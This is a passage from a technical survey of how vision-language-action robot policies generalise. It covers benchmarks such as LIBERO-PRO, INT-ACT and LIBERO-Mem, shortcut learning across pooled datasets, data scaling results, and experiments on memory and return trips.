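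The effect of rewording an instruction depends on how much the scene reveals about the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that every task in the Object suite has its own arrangement of groceries, so the image alone is enough to identify the task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene and only the instructions distinguish them. On reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99% in Object but 53% in Goal, a gap that the average across suites hides.

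*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0.5 still completed 56% of rollouts in Object and 73% in Long. It completed only 11% in Goal, about what one would expect from choosing among ten tasks at random. But Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions seriously reduced performance only in Long. That result is hard to reconcile with the design of Goal, where a policy needs the instruction to identify the task.

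VLAs therefore do not ignore language in general. When Chen and colleagues, who proposed the lookup policy, changed several parts of the instruction at once in Goal, π0.5 carried out a different task from its training in 21 of 30 rollouts, so the words changed its behaviour, but not in the way the request required. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) adds that LIBERO's short, formulaic instructions and constrained scenes probably understate how much language matters elsewhere. A household kitchen is more like Goal than Object, since a person might ask for dozens of different things at the same counter.

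### Objects that have moved or disappeared

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with cruder changes. In one example, the instruction was "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the bottle of dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish, the arm made nearly the same movement as before. They also shifted objects by increasing distances, and OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, presumably metres, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

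A test by Chen and colleagues, using π0.5 and a task from the Object suite, shows such an error from start to finish. In the demonstrations, the grocery item named in the instruction always stands in the same slot on the table. Chen and colleagues swapped its position with another item's, then moved the other item 10 centimetres out of the slot. The instruction stayed the same, and the item it named was still on the table.

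In all nine rollouts, the arm set off towards the old slot, adjusted for the 10-centimetre shift as it got closer, and smoothly picked up the displaced item, which was the wrong one. If the policy had merely repeated recorded coordinates, the gripper would have closed beside that item, and if the policy had searched for the item in the instruction, the arm would have gone to a different part of the table. Instead, the memorised location determined which object the arm approached, and the camera images guided the approach. π0.5 could usually handle the shift itself. When Chen and colleagues left the named item in its slot but moved it by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts.

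The published LIBERO-PRO scores for changed instructions were unreliable because of a fault in the test program. The program took each instruction from a file name that still contained the old wording, so the policy received the original instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal. Models therefore appeared robust to rewording that they never received, and they were almost certain to fail at new tasks. If the gibberish instructions went through the same program, they never reached the policy either. The fault did not affect the tests with moved objects because their instructions did not change.

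The maintainers of LIBERO-PRO have acknowledged the problem, and Chen and colleagues reran the tests with the fix. They also checked that the new tasks were possible. A scripted controller that read the new instruction and knew where everything was succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts at the new Object tasks, on which π0.5 scored 11%. The corrected success rates, from 500 rollouts per figure, are:

| Model and suite | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | New task |
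|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| π0.5, Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

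The correction changes the numbers but not the main finding. Both models handle new wording but fail at most tasks that require a different movement, which would be expected if narrow demonstrations had let them learn something close to a lookup. GR00T N1.7 loses nearly all of its score when two objects are swapped. Its score on new tasks is near 10% in three suites, which could mean that it solved one task in ten reliably and never solved the others. Zhou and colleagues had measured 38% for π0.5 with moved objects in the Goal suite, close to the 34% in the corrected run.

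### Familiar parts in new combinations

In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but when asked to do one and then the other, it consistently failed and produced fragments of movements from its training. Halfway through the combined task, the bowl is on the stove and the robot still has to turn the knob. The demonstrations of the bowl task stop at that point, and those of the knob task start with the bowl somewhere else, so the training data includes both skills but not the transition between them.

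*AC-VLA* (2026) proposes two causes for these failures. Models may learn a whole trajectory as one piece instead of the skills that make it up. They may also rely too much on surface textures in the wrist camera's image and too little on the layout of the whole scene.

LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, grades the difficulty of such tests. Its paper, *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, distinguishes in-distribution tests from tests of compositional generalisation (new combinations of familiar elements) and domain generalisation (conditions outside the training range). π0.5 did best of the models, but it scored much higher on new spatial combinations (64.0%) than on new task combinations (21.2%). The paper attributes the failures mainly to unstable perception and a breakdown in the link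 between request and action.

### Right object, failed grasp

The LIBERO tests score only whether the robot finishes the task. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the choice of object and the grasp separately. Its suite of 50 simulated tasks, called INT-ACT, includes unfamiliar objects, unusual wording and distracting clutter. The models had trained on BridgeV2, a large set of real robot recordings, and the simulator imitates the setup in those recordings. The researchers recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task. Each model made 72 attempts per task.

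The version of π0 that its developers had pretrained on robot data approached the correct object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the task in 30.4%. Fang and colleagues call this an intention-action gap, meaning that the model works out what to do but cannot reliably do it. The models in *RoboSemanticBench* could grasp but chose badly, probably because the choice was harder. Many INT-ACT scenes contain only the object to pick up and the place to put it, so approaching the correct object takes little understanding. When Fang and colleagues described the object indirectly and added distractors, π0 approached the correct one in only 39% of attempts. In one such scene, the robot had to pick up a carrot, described as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, with a toy bunny beside it as a distractor.

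The gap is weaker evidence of trouble with novelty than it first appears, because π0 also showed it on the original, familiar tasks, where it approached the correct object in 99% of attempts but finished only 48%. Unfamiliar objects were also sometimes easier. The robots usually grasped a Coke can, which BridgeV2 does not contain, more often than a carrot, which it contains many times, so shape evidently mattered more than familiarity. A second version of π0, which started from the VLM and learned robot control from BridgeV2 alone, did better when both objects were new (76%) than on the original tasks (68%).

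In one comparison, Fang and colleagues isolated a problem with training coverage by keeping the object to be grasped the same and changing only where the robot had to put it, for instance onto a keyboard instead of a plate. The grasp should have been identical, but its success rate changed by up to 40 percentage points. The models had not learned grasping as a skill independent of the rest of the task.

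### Driving instead of grasping

The robot with the glass of water has to find its way through a home as well as handle objects. Salimpour and Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, tested whether VLAs can learn to drive a wheeled robot. In a simulator, they fine-tuned π0.5, GR00T N1.6, OpenVLA-OFT and the small model SmolVLA, along with ACT, an imitation-learning policy that is not a VLA. The policies had to output forward and turning speeds. GR00T N1.6 did best under training conditions, followed by π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT and ACT mostly failed even under those conditions, so we can't tell whether novelty caused their failures in new ones.

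Visual changes did the least harm. GR00T N1.6 stayed above roughly 70% with new scenes, camera views, starting positions and target positions. Camera changes caused heavy losses in LIBERO-Plus, but here the experimenters moved an overhead camera while the robot kept its own forward view. In trials on a physical robot, a new viewpoint did no harm as long as one camera still had the target in view.

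Changes of meaning were much harder. All the models struggled when the instruction named a kind of object missing from the navigation recordings, such as a sofa. None could drive to "Finland's flag", although a VLM could probably recognize it. GR00T N1.6 and π0.5 both handled "human" in place of "person", and GR00T N1.6 also recognized a chair when the instruction described it as the object to sit on.

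In the spatial tests, Salimpour and Hazara asked for distances and angles that were missing from the training data, such as 2.5 metres. No model generalised well to them. When the robots had to follow a painted line for longer than in training, GR00T N1.6 became much less accurate, while π0.5 stayed more accurate.

The procedural tests used a robot that had learned to visit a person, a cone and a chair in a set order. Given a new order, GR00T N1.6 failed. π0.5 began to follow the new order but did not always finish. This task had only ten training recordings, too few to expect good results from any model. None of the five models showed reliable memory of objects that had left the camera's view, which is a serious limitation for a robot that has to return to a place it can no longer see.

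### Objections to the simulated evidence

Nearly all of these results concern models fine-tuned on a small, repetitive set of demonstrations. In its last stage of training, the π0.5 in the LIBERO tests learned 40 tasks from recordings in which the objects' positions hardly vary. Its failures may reflect that stage more than a general weakness of robot foundation models. Fang and colleagues found some support for this when they directly questioned PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0. It showed a fair understanding of their instructions and scenes, but much of that ability was missing from the robot policy.

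The objection narrows the conclusion, but the results still matter because most users will fine-tune a model on their own robot and tasks, and they need to know whether it will then handle objects missing from their recordings. Some of the benefit of broad pretraining also appears to survive fine-tuning. π0 and π0.5 both learned LIBERO from the same kind of demonstrations, yet π0.5 scores 65 points higher when the camera is moved. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot establish that pretraining caused the gap. Researchers have also reduced several of the performance losses by retraining on more varied data.

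The simulator can distort results. Its images are cleaner than real ones and its physics is simpler, and a policy may fail because of a rendering quirk that would not occur in a real home. Fang and colleagues chose a simulator whose scores track real-world performance fairly closely, but its method of pasting objects onto photographs made it awkward to vary lighting or camera position. A program that generates thousands of cases may also produce impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues guard against this for one group of tasks with a scripted controller. Fei and colleagues sorted their cases by how many of four models solved them, and a case that none of the four solved may be impossible for any policy.

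Their benchmark also leaves out cases that all or most models solved, so models score lower on it than they would on a random sample. The effect is modest. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% before this selection and 56.4% after it. A larger problem is that researchers chose the size of each disturbance. In most homes, objects change places every day but a camera is rarely turned by 75 degrees, so an overall score that counts both equally cannot predict how often a household robot would fail.

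## Experiments that change the training data

The simulated tests show which changes make a finished model fail, but not whether its training data caused the failure, which could also come from the network or its pretraining. To find out, researchers train the same kind of model on different versions of the data and give each resulting model the same test.

### Training without the instruction

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained a VLA without ever giving it instructions, so it could infer the task only from the image. On 24 tasks in the household simulator RoboCasa, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a model of the same design that received instructions. Its success rate was 99.6% in LIBERO's Object suite but 9.8% in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene and the success rate with instructions was 97.4%.

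A third experiment used BridgeV2 and Fractal, another large set of real robot recordings, both of which have more varied scenes. The training loss, which measures how far the predicted movements are from the recorded ones, was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. In SimplerEnv, a simulator with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary model of the same design succeeded in 55.2% of attempts.

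Lian and colleagues regard the two losses as comparable and conclude that the model can identify the task from lighting or background even in varied recordings. Calling the losses comparable is generous, since 0.13 is over 60% higher than 0.08. Many recorded moments also show the arm already halfway to an object, so the model can predict the next movement without using the background. The experiment is better evidence that training loss poorly predicts behaviour in new scenes, because a difference of 0.05 in loss accompanied a difference of about 55 percentage points in success rate.

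The paper also gives a limit on what such data can teach about language:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image. If every picture of a cabinet goes with "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and the instruction doesn't help the model predict the action. In Goal, with ten equally common tasks in one scene, the right side is 3.3 bits.

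The training objective also matters. Lian and colleagues changed it to reward internal action signals that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the picture alone. Using the same recordings, they raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### Moving the objects during training

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) widened the range of object positions in the training data step by step. A simulated arm faced an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and the instruction named the one to grasp. A program that knew the objects' exact positions supplied the demonstrations. In the easiest version, each object stayed within its own region of 4 by 6 centimetres, much as in LIBERO. The regions then grew until, in the hardest version, any object could be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimetres.

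The researchers retrained the model for each version, so the test positions always came from the same range as the training positions. The results below are percentages of attempts for SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters.

| Where each object can be | Grasps the named object | Grasps any object | Ends within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
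| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere | 2 | 12 | 4 |

When each object had its own region, the arm nearly always went to the correct region. The model must also have used the camera, because a fixed movement to the middle of the largest regions would have ended within 5 centimetres of the object only about half the time. Similarly, in LIBERO, π0.5 moved to a memorised slot and then adjusted to the item there.

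The figures from Emukpere and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the grasping skill survives while the link between the instruction and the object breaks. The rate of grasping any object fell from 98% to 12%, so the arm had also lost most of its grasping skill. With a single object on the table, when the instruction no longer mattered, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts. Adding a second object reduced that to 2%, so choosing between objects was also a problem.

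Their other experiment isolates the choice better. With the small regions, each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in the other two only at test time, so SmolVLA had seen every object and practised reaching into every region. It succeeded in 44% of attempts with familiar pairings and 0% with new ones. The arm ended near the named object in 100% of attempts with familiar pairings but only 2% with new ones, though it still grasped something in 31% of the attempts with new pairings. SmolVLA had to use the picture to find the mug in any of the three training regions, but learning to do this did not help it find the mug in the other two. Emukpere and colleagues did not run this test on π0.5.

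### Shortcuts between pooled datasets

Large robot datasets often have gaps of this kind because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection also used to train π0. The images within each dataset varied far less than those in ordinary image collections, and the datasets hardly overlapped. In one simulated test, three policies trained on the pool were told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different laboratory's recordings.

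The paper measures how much an irrelevant feature v, such as the camera's viewpoint, reveals about a relevant one u, such as the target object. Suppose that two datasets of equal size share no viewpoints and no objects, and that viewpoint and object are independent within each. The strength of the association, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

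C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. The formula holds because I(u, v) is one bit, since the viewpoint identifies which dataset a recording belongs to, and H(u) + H(v) is 2 + C/2. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one object, C is 0 and the association is perfect. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common objects, C is 8 and the association drops to 1/3, but the viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty. The datasets need to have viewpoints or objects in common to remove that clue.

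Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO. Their training data paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, and they crossed these pairings at test time. When the training data was narrow, all three of their models, including π0, failed completely on the crossed pairings. The models began to succeed when each range contained more varied viewpoints or when the two ranges were closer together. However, when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten because every task was given its own viewpoint, one model's success on the crossed pairings fell to zero, since each viewpoint now identified a task.

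They found the same effect on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on recordings of two objects, each seen only from its own camera position. When they swapped the positions, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts and often carried out the task it had seen from that viewpoint in training. They then added recordings of a third object from both positions. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%, although the data still didn't include them, and the model stopped carrying out the wrong task.

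The third object also made the dataset larger, which could have helped by itself. However, when Xing and colleagues instead used an image generator to redraw the existing recordings from the other viewpoint, success rose to 55% without new demonstrations. π0 could therefore recombine familiar parts after training on a few linking examples, which SmolVLA failed to do with its objects and regions. π0 is about seven times larger, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks.

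### Which behaviour takes over

If a model has tied each instruction to a familiar movement, its errors should look like tasks from its training. Chen and colleagues tested this on π0.5 in 381 rollouts in which they altered the instruction or scene of a LIBERO task. A person watched each rollout and compared it with the original task, the altered task and the other training tasks. π0.5 followed the original task in 52% of rollouts, followed a different training task in 15%, and combined pieces of several tasks in five rollouts. In total, 69% followed familiar behaviour. π0.5 did roughly what the altered task required in 27%, and only 4% had no coherent movement.

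Two of the alterations were mild enough that the familiar behaviour could still be right. Excluding them, the share of rollouts showing familiar behaviour rises to 87% of 291. A second person independently labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed in 91% of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests.

Chen and colleagues then looked for where in the network the behaviour is selected. They kept the scene and the instruction the same, but at every decision they replaced the signals that π0.5's action expert receives from the VLM with signals computed from a different task's first image and instruction. They tested 50 pairs of tasks four times each. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 control rollouts. The same swap in GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 rollouts.

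No rollout completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the inserted signals came from a single old image and the action expert no longer received an up-to-date view. The signals also carried information about both the image and the instruction, so this experiment can't separate their effects. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the image the same and changed only the instruction behind the signals, for one decision. The predicted movement shifted towards the recorded movement of the inserted task. The average alignment was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The instruction therefore helps to select a familiar movement before the action expert computes the details.

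### Training on pairs of scenes

To test whether narrow data caused this habit, Chen and colleagues added scenes in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They took a LIBERO demonstration, mirrored the scene and the path of the gripper, and had a controller replay the mirrored path in the simulator. They kept the result only if the task succeeded. Their full method, which they call equivariant counterfactual training, also puts each demonstration and its counterpart into the same training update and adds their losses:

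L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

The instruction ℓ is the same in both terms, so the model can get both right only by using the scenes s and s′ to choose between the movements a and a′.

Averaged over the four suites, π0.5's success rate rose from 36% to 59% with swapped object positions and from 21% to 28% on new tasks. Most of the gain with swapped positions came from the added data, since the model reached 56% without the pairing. The final rates of 59% and 28% are still far below the model's success rate on the original tasks, which was over 90%.

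The added scenes helped when a request changed the destination, but not when it changed the object. Every instruction in the Spatial suite names the same black bowl. When the researchers asked for the bowl to go to a new destination, the original π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts and the retrained model did so in 3 of 30. When they asked for a different object, both models usually still picked up the bowl. In the Goal suite, the added scenes showed the same destinations in different places, but a model could still ignore the object's name in the Spatial data. This is some of the most direct evidence that training coverage causes these failures, although the comparison is imperfect because the retrained model also had its language model frozen during fine-tuning.

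In an early version of the method, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object suite's scenes front to back, and the model's success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required a different reach, but their main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so neither the instruction nor the image made clear which of the two movements was right. A policy that guessed would succeed about half the time. This one did worse, perhaps because it could change its guess with each new action chunk.

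Mirroring left to right avoided the problem, with 93% success on the ordinary tasks. Adding shifted scenes to the front-to-back version also avoided it, with 97% success. However, success with swapped positions stayed at 1% to 2% for both versions in these trial runs, which used only the Object suite. Success with swapped positions reached 71% only in the main experiment, which trained on all four suites. A visible difference between the scenes made the added data learnable, but it was not enough to improve success with swapped positions.

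In the test on a real arm, each model learned from 400 demonstrations. In each one, a person guided the arm by hand to put one of four objects, such as a Coke can or a purple cube, into a box. One model's demonstrations all used a single layout, while the others had 100 in each of four layouts: the original and three mirrored ones.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
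|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| New-looking can at unseen positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans exchanged | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

For the last row, the researchers trained separate versions of the four-layout models without the layout that matched the exchanged cans.

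Success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40 with no extra demonstrations. Most of the gain came from using four layouts, and the five further successes with pairing could be due to chance. Adding more demonstrations in one layout barely helped. Including trials with the new-looking can, a model trained on 100 demonstrations in that layout succeeded in 1 of 50 trials at unseen positions, and the model trained on 400 succeeded in 3. The result shows that varying positions works better than repeating one layout. It doesn't show whether mirrored layouts work better than ordinary variety, because Chen and colleagues did not train a model on 400 demonstrations with the objects scattered at random.

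Pairing had a clearer effect in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark whose recordings already show the same drawers and switches in different places. Training on pairs drawn from these recordings raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

### Amount and variety

Robotics researchers were already familiar with the idea that variety matters more than repetition. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports on policies that each learned a single task, such as pouring water or placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. They varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately.

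Performance in new places with new objects followed a power law:

Y = βXᵅ

In the fitted curve, the distance from a perfect score shrinks as the number of training places, each with its own object, increases. For the mouse task, the score was 0.93 with 32 places, and the curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191. On these figures, the distance roughly halves each time the number of places quadruples. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each, success rates on four tasks were 85% to 92.5% in eight new places.

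These policies received no instruction and had only one task, so they could not pick the wrong task. They also depended on pretraining. When the image network had not been pretrained on other images, the score for pouring water was 0.03 instead of 0.90.

Studies of larger models have since found steady gains from more hours of data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success kept rising between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of robot recordings. *UniWAM* (2026) found that performance in unfamiliar conditions improved as the data grew from 250 to 5,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robots did better as pretraining on videos of people grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

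The most detailed results come from the robot company AgiBot. Its model, described in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), predicts how the scene should look a moment later, then works out the movements that lead there. The researchers tested it without fine-tuning on 100 tasks whose scenes, lighting and individual objects were absent from the training data. On the main robot, the success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 27.3% with 5,000 hours and 44.1% with 30,000.

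Success rates varied widely between skills. Wiping had 824 hours of recordings and succeeded in 76.7% of attempts, while sweeping, a similar motion, had 65 hours and succeeded in 3.3%. Working a zip had 16 hours and failed in all 240 attempts across all versions of the model and two robots. Across 19 groups of skills, the correlation between success and the logarithm of the hours was 0.80, after a standard transformation of the success rates. Based on the fitted line, ten times as many hours would raise a skill's success rate from 10% to about 44%.

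Zips are also harder to handle than most objects, so some of this correlation may reflect difficulty. But performance on straightening objects, which had 511 hours in the full dataset, rose from 0% with up to 5,000 hours of total data to 30% with 30,000, though the task was no easier. The same pattern appeared in instructions that refer to order, such as "second from the left", which made up 0.13% of the training data. The robot reached the right object in only 13% of attempts. References to shape were an exception, since they were also rare, at 0.67%, but the robot reached the right object in 90% of attempts.

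Useful variety can also come from data without robot movements. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) compared 89 policies. The baseline learned from 523 hours of recordings from the target robots. The researchers added different combinations of images with questions about objects and positions, written descriptions of the robot recordings, recordings from other robots, videos of people, and robot movements converted into symbols.

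Training on images with text, written descriptions or data from other robots improved performance under changed lighting and camera settings, on unfamiliar tasks, and in following instructions. None significantly changed success on familiar tasks in normal conditions, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed the benefit. Training on movements converted into symbols gave no significant gain. Human videos helped when a VLM had written descriptions of them. With all the useful sources combined, the model succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks.

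Lin and colleagues also tested objects that were not in the target robot's data. Ordinary image-and-text data and descriptions of human videos helped more with these objects than descriptions of the robot recordings did. Coverage could explain this, because new descriptions of old recordings don't add any objects.

### Would more data close the gaps?

The rising curves support the view that robot models simply need more data, as language models did, and AgiBot's curve shows no sign of levelling off. But the curves can't show whether hours or variety made the difference, because in these studies more hours also brought in more places, objects and movements. In AgiBot's study, more data generally meant longer training too, because each model trained for one pass through its data or until it reached a computing limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that experiments which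 vary hours and variety separately are still rare.

Adding more recordings of the same kind helped little or not at all. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping in the 2024 study, as did repeated demonstrations in one layout on Chen and colleagues' real arm. Chen and colleagues also trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. Success with swapped positions hardly changed in three suites and fell from 40% to 24% in the Object suite. More data of the same kind will therefore not close the gaps. Broad collections plausibly could, but progress on rare skills will be slow if they stay as rare as zips are in AgiBot's data.

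The opposing position is that new data helps only if it contains the right contrasts, meaning recordings in which the same words call for different movements or the same view goes with different tasks. The best evidence comes from Chen et al. and Xing et al., who removed specific errors by adding small amounts of targeted data or by allocating the same number of demonstrations differently.

Emukpere and colleagues' hardest test seems to contradict this view. With objects placed anywhere, the training data contained every contrast the model needed. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. However, the models may not have been trained for long enough. Each demonstration has about 50 recorded moments, so the larger set has about 5 million. With the paper's default settings, training uses 3.84 million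 examples, too few to cover every moment even once. The result shows that contrasts in the data are not enough by themselves, but it is weak evidence that ten times more data doesn't help.

The word "only" is also too strong. Lin and colleagues' image-and-text data improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, though they did not design it to provide contrasts for a robot. The data may have provided contrasts anyway, since the answer to a question about where an object is depends on the picture. Contrasts in position or wording also don't teach fine control, so a robot that has never worked a zip needs practice with zips. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision as a largely separate problem from coping with new conditions.

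The evidence favours collecting deliberate contrasts when a developer knows which distinction a model is missing and can collect only a limited number of demonstrations. Someone with 400 demonstrations should spread them over several layouts. Another thousand outward trips would add little for the robot that carries water to the bedroom, because none of them would pair the view from the bedside with a different destination. Broad collection remains useful for gaps that nobody has identified. No study has yet compared it with deliberate contrasts at the same number of hours and amount of training.

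## Experiments on remembering, going back and undoing

More varied demonstrations can teach a policy to respond only to differences that its inputs show. Most VLAs receive no information about the past, and nothing at the bedside shows the robot where its trip began. The errand with the glass of water is an invented example, but researchers have tested its difficulties separately on robots that had to put things back, count what they had done, or perform a familiar movement in the opposite direction.

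### What the return trip requires

To go back the way it came, the robot needs a record of its route, a way to produce the return movements, and a link from the words "go back" to both. Any one of these can be missing on its own, and each missing piece causes a different failure.

Suppose a robot lacks only a record of where its errand began. It can turn round in a hallway with four doors and drive through any of them, and it has learned to start a return trip when someone asks. Some errands begin in the kitchen and others in the study. When asked to return from the bedroom, the robot leaves smoothly and enters whichever room was the more common destination in its training data. If every errand had begun in the kitchen, training could have stored that destination in the network's parameters, and nobody would notice the missing record until an errand began somewhere else.

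Suppose a robot has a complete log of its route, but its training recordings contain no return trips. It can identify the right door from the log, but its policy's output is unreliable from the first action of the return. Driving backwards would keep the hallway looking familiar, but the policy would have to output the opposite of the commands paired with those views in the recordings.

A robot that has the log and has practised return trips can still fail to use the log when told to "go back the way you came". If the people who labelled those trips always wrote "return to the kitchen", the robot may respond to the request by going to the kitchen even when it came from the study. To learn to connect the request to the log, the policy needs demonstrations in which the same request leads to different doors and the log shows which door is right.

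### When two moments look alike

Chung, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation*, give a formal condition for a non-Markovian task. Let v₁ and v₂ be the camera images at two moments, and let h₁ and h₂ be all the images up to each of those moments. In slightly simplified notation, the task contains two moments for which

v₁ ≈ v₂ but P(a₁ | h₁, ℓ) ≠ P(a₂ | h₂, ℓ)

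Here P gives the probabilities of the correct actions, and the instruction ℓ is the same at both moments. The images also match, but the correct action differs because of what happened earlier. A policy that receives only the image and the instruction produces the same action probabilities at both moments, so no amount of training can make it correct at both.

The body readings must also match, or the policy could use them to tell the moments apart. *UniMem* (Osterberg, Wang and Schwager, 2026) gives the simplest case, an arm that moves forward and then back along the same path. At every point, the image and the joint readings are the same in both directions, but the correct commands are opposite.

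Suppose a robot has to reverse down a six-metre hallway, and at each point half of its demonstrations go one way and half go the other. A policy trained with flow matching would choose each direction about half the time. If one action chunk lasts half a second and covers 25 centimetres, the direct trip takes 24 chunks, or 12 seconds. If the robot instead picks a random direction for each chunk, and can only go one way from the bedroom end, the trip takes an average of 24² = 576 chunks, or almost five minutes.

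The robot at the bedside has some clues that this calculation leaves out. Its hand is empty and the person has given it a new instruction, so a well-trained policy could at least infer that it should leave the room. But these clues don't show where it should go. Whether the errand began in the kitchen or the study, the robot ends up with the same view, the same empty hand and the same request, but it should go through a different door in each case.

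Osterberg and colleagues measured the effect of memory by training versions of π0.5 with and without it. In simulation, the version without memory succeeded in only 52% of attempts to lift a box and put it down once, because it could not distinguish lifting from lowering. The version with memory succeeded in 100%. When the task was to return the box to its original location, the score for accurate placement was 6% without memory and 79% with it. On a real arm, the policy without memory succeeded in 13% of attempts to measure a hammer with a tape measure, and moved back and forth during the task. When the task was to put three scoops of beans in a bowl, it never stopped scooping. All versions had learned these movements from demonstrations, so missing motions can't explain the difference.

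LIBERO-Mem, a benchmark by Chung and colleagues, has ten simulated tasks that test a robot's memory. The robot may have to lift a bowl and put it back on its plate up to seven times, swap identical bowls, or deal with a bowl hidden in a basket. π0 completed half the steps of the easiest task and none in the other nine, an average of 5%. The researchers' own model averaged 14.8%, even though they told it the correct next step throughout.

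Some tasks that seem to require memory still leave a visible clue. In *HeLM*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 without memory on the same benchmark and counted whole tasks instead of steps. It succeeded in 10% of attempts at the tasks with long counts and swaps, but in 87.5% of attempts at the two tasks with a hidden bowl. In those two, the robot puts the bowl in the closest basket and then moves either that basket or the empty one. This is probably because the basket holding the bowl is still the closest one once the bowl is hidden, so the robot can identify it without memory.

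### A box carried to the garage and back

An engineering student at the University of Toronto spent six weeks training a vision-language-action (VLA) model for the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a Stanford contest in simulated household tasks, and described some of its failures in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*. In one, the robot carried a box to the garage and left without putting it down. In another, the robot was halfway through an open doorway when it tried to open the door again and collided with it.

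The student thinks the policy failed because it had no information about what it had already done. This explains the failure with the door better than the one with the box. A robot in the middle of a doorway may not have the door in view, so its images could resemble those from before it opened the door. But the robot that left the garage was still holding the box, and its current images and joint readings showed that. Even a policy without memory could have learned that when it is in a garage, it should put down whatever it is holding. The entry scored only 1.78% in the contest, so a general lack of skill is another possible cause.

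The team improved navigation by making the robot look and replan less often. At first, the policy computed a new plan at every step and averaged it with earlier plans for the same moment. The team then had the robot execute 50 actions, about two seconds of movement, before computing another plan. Success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%.

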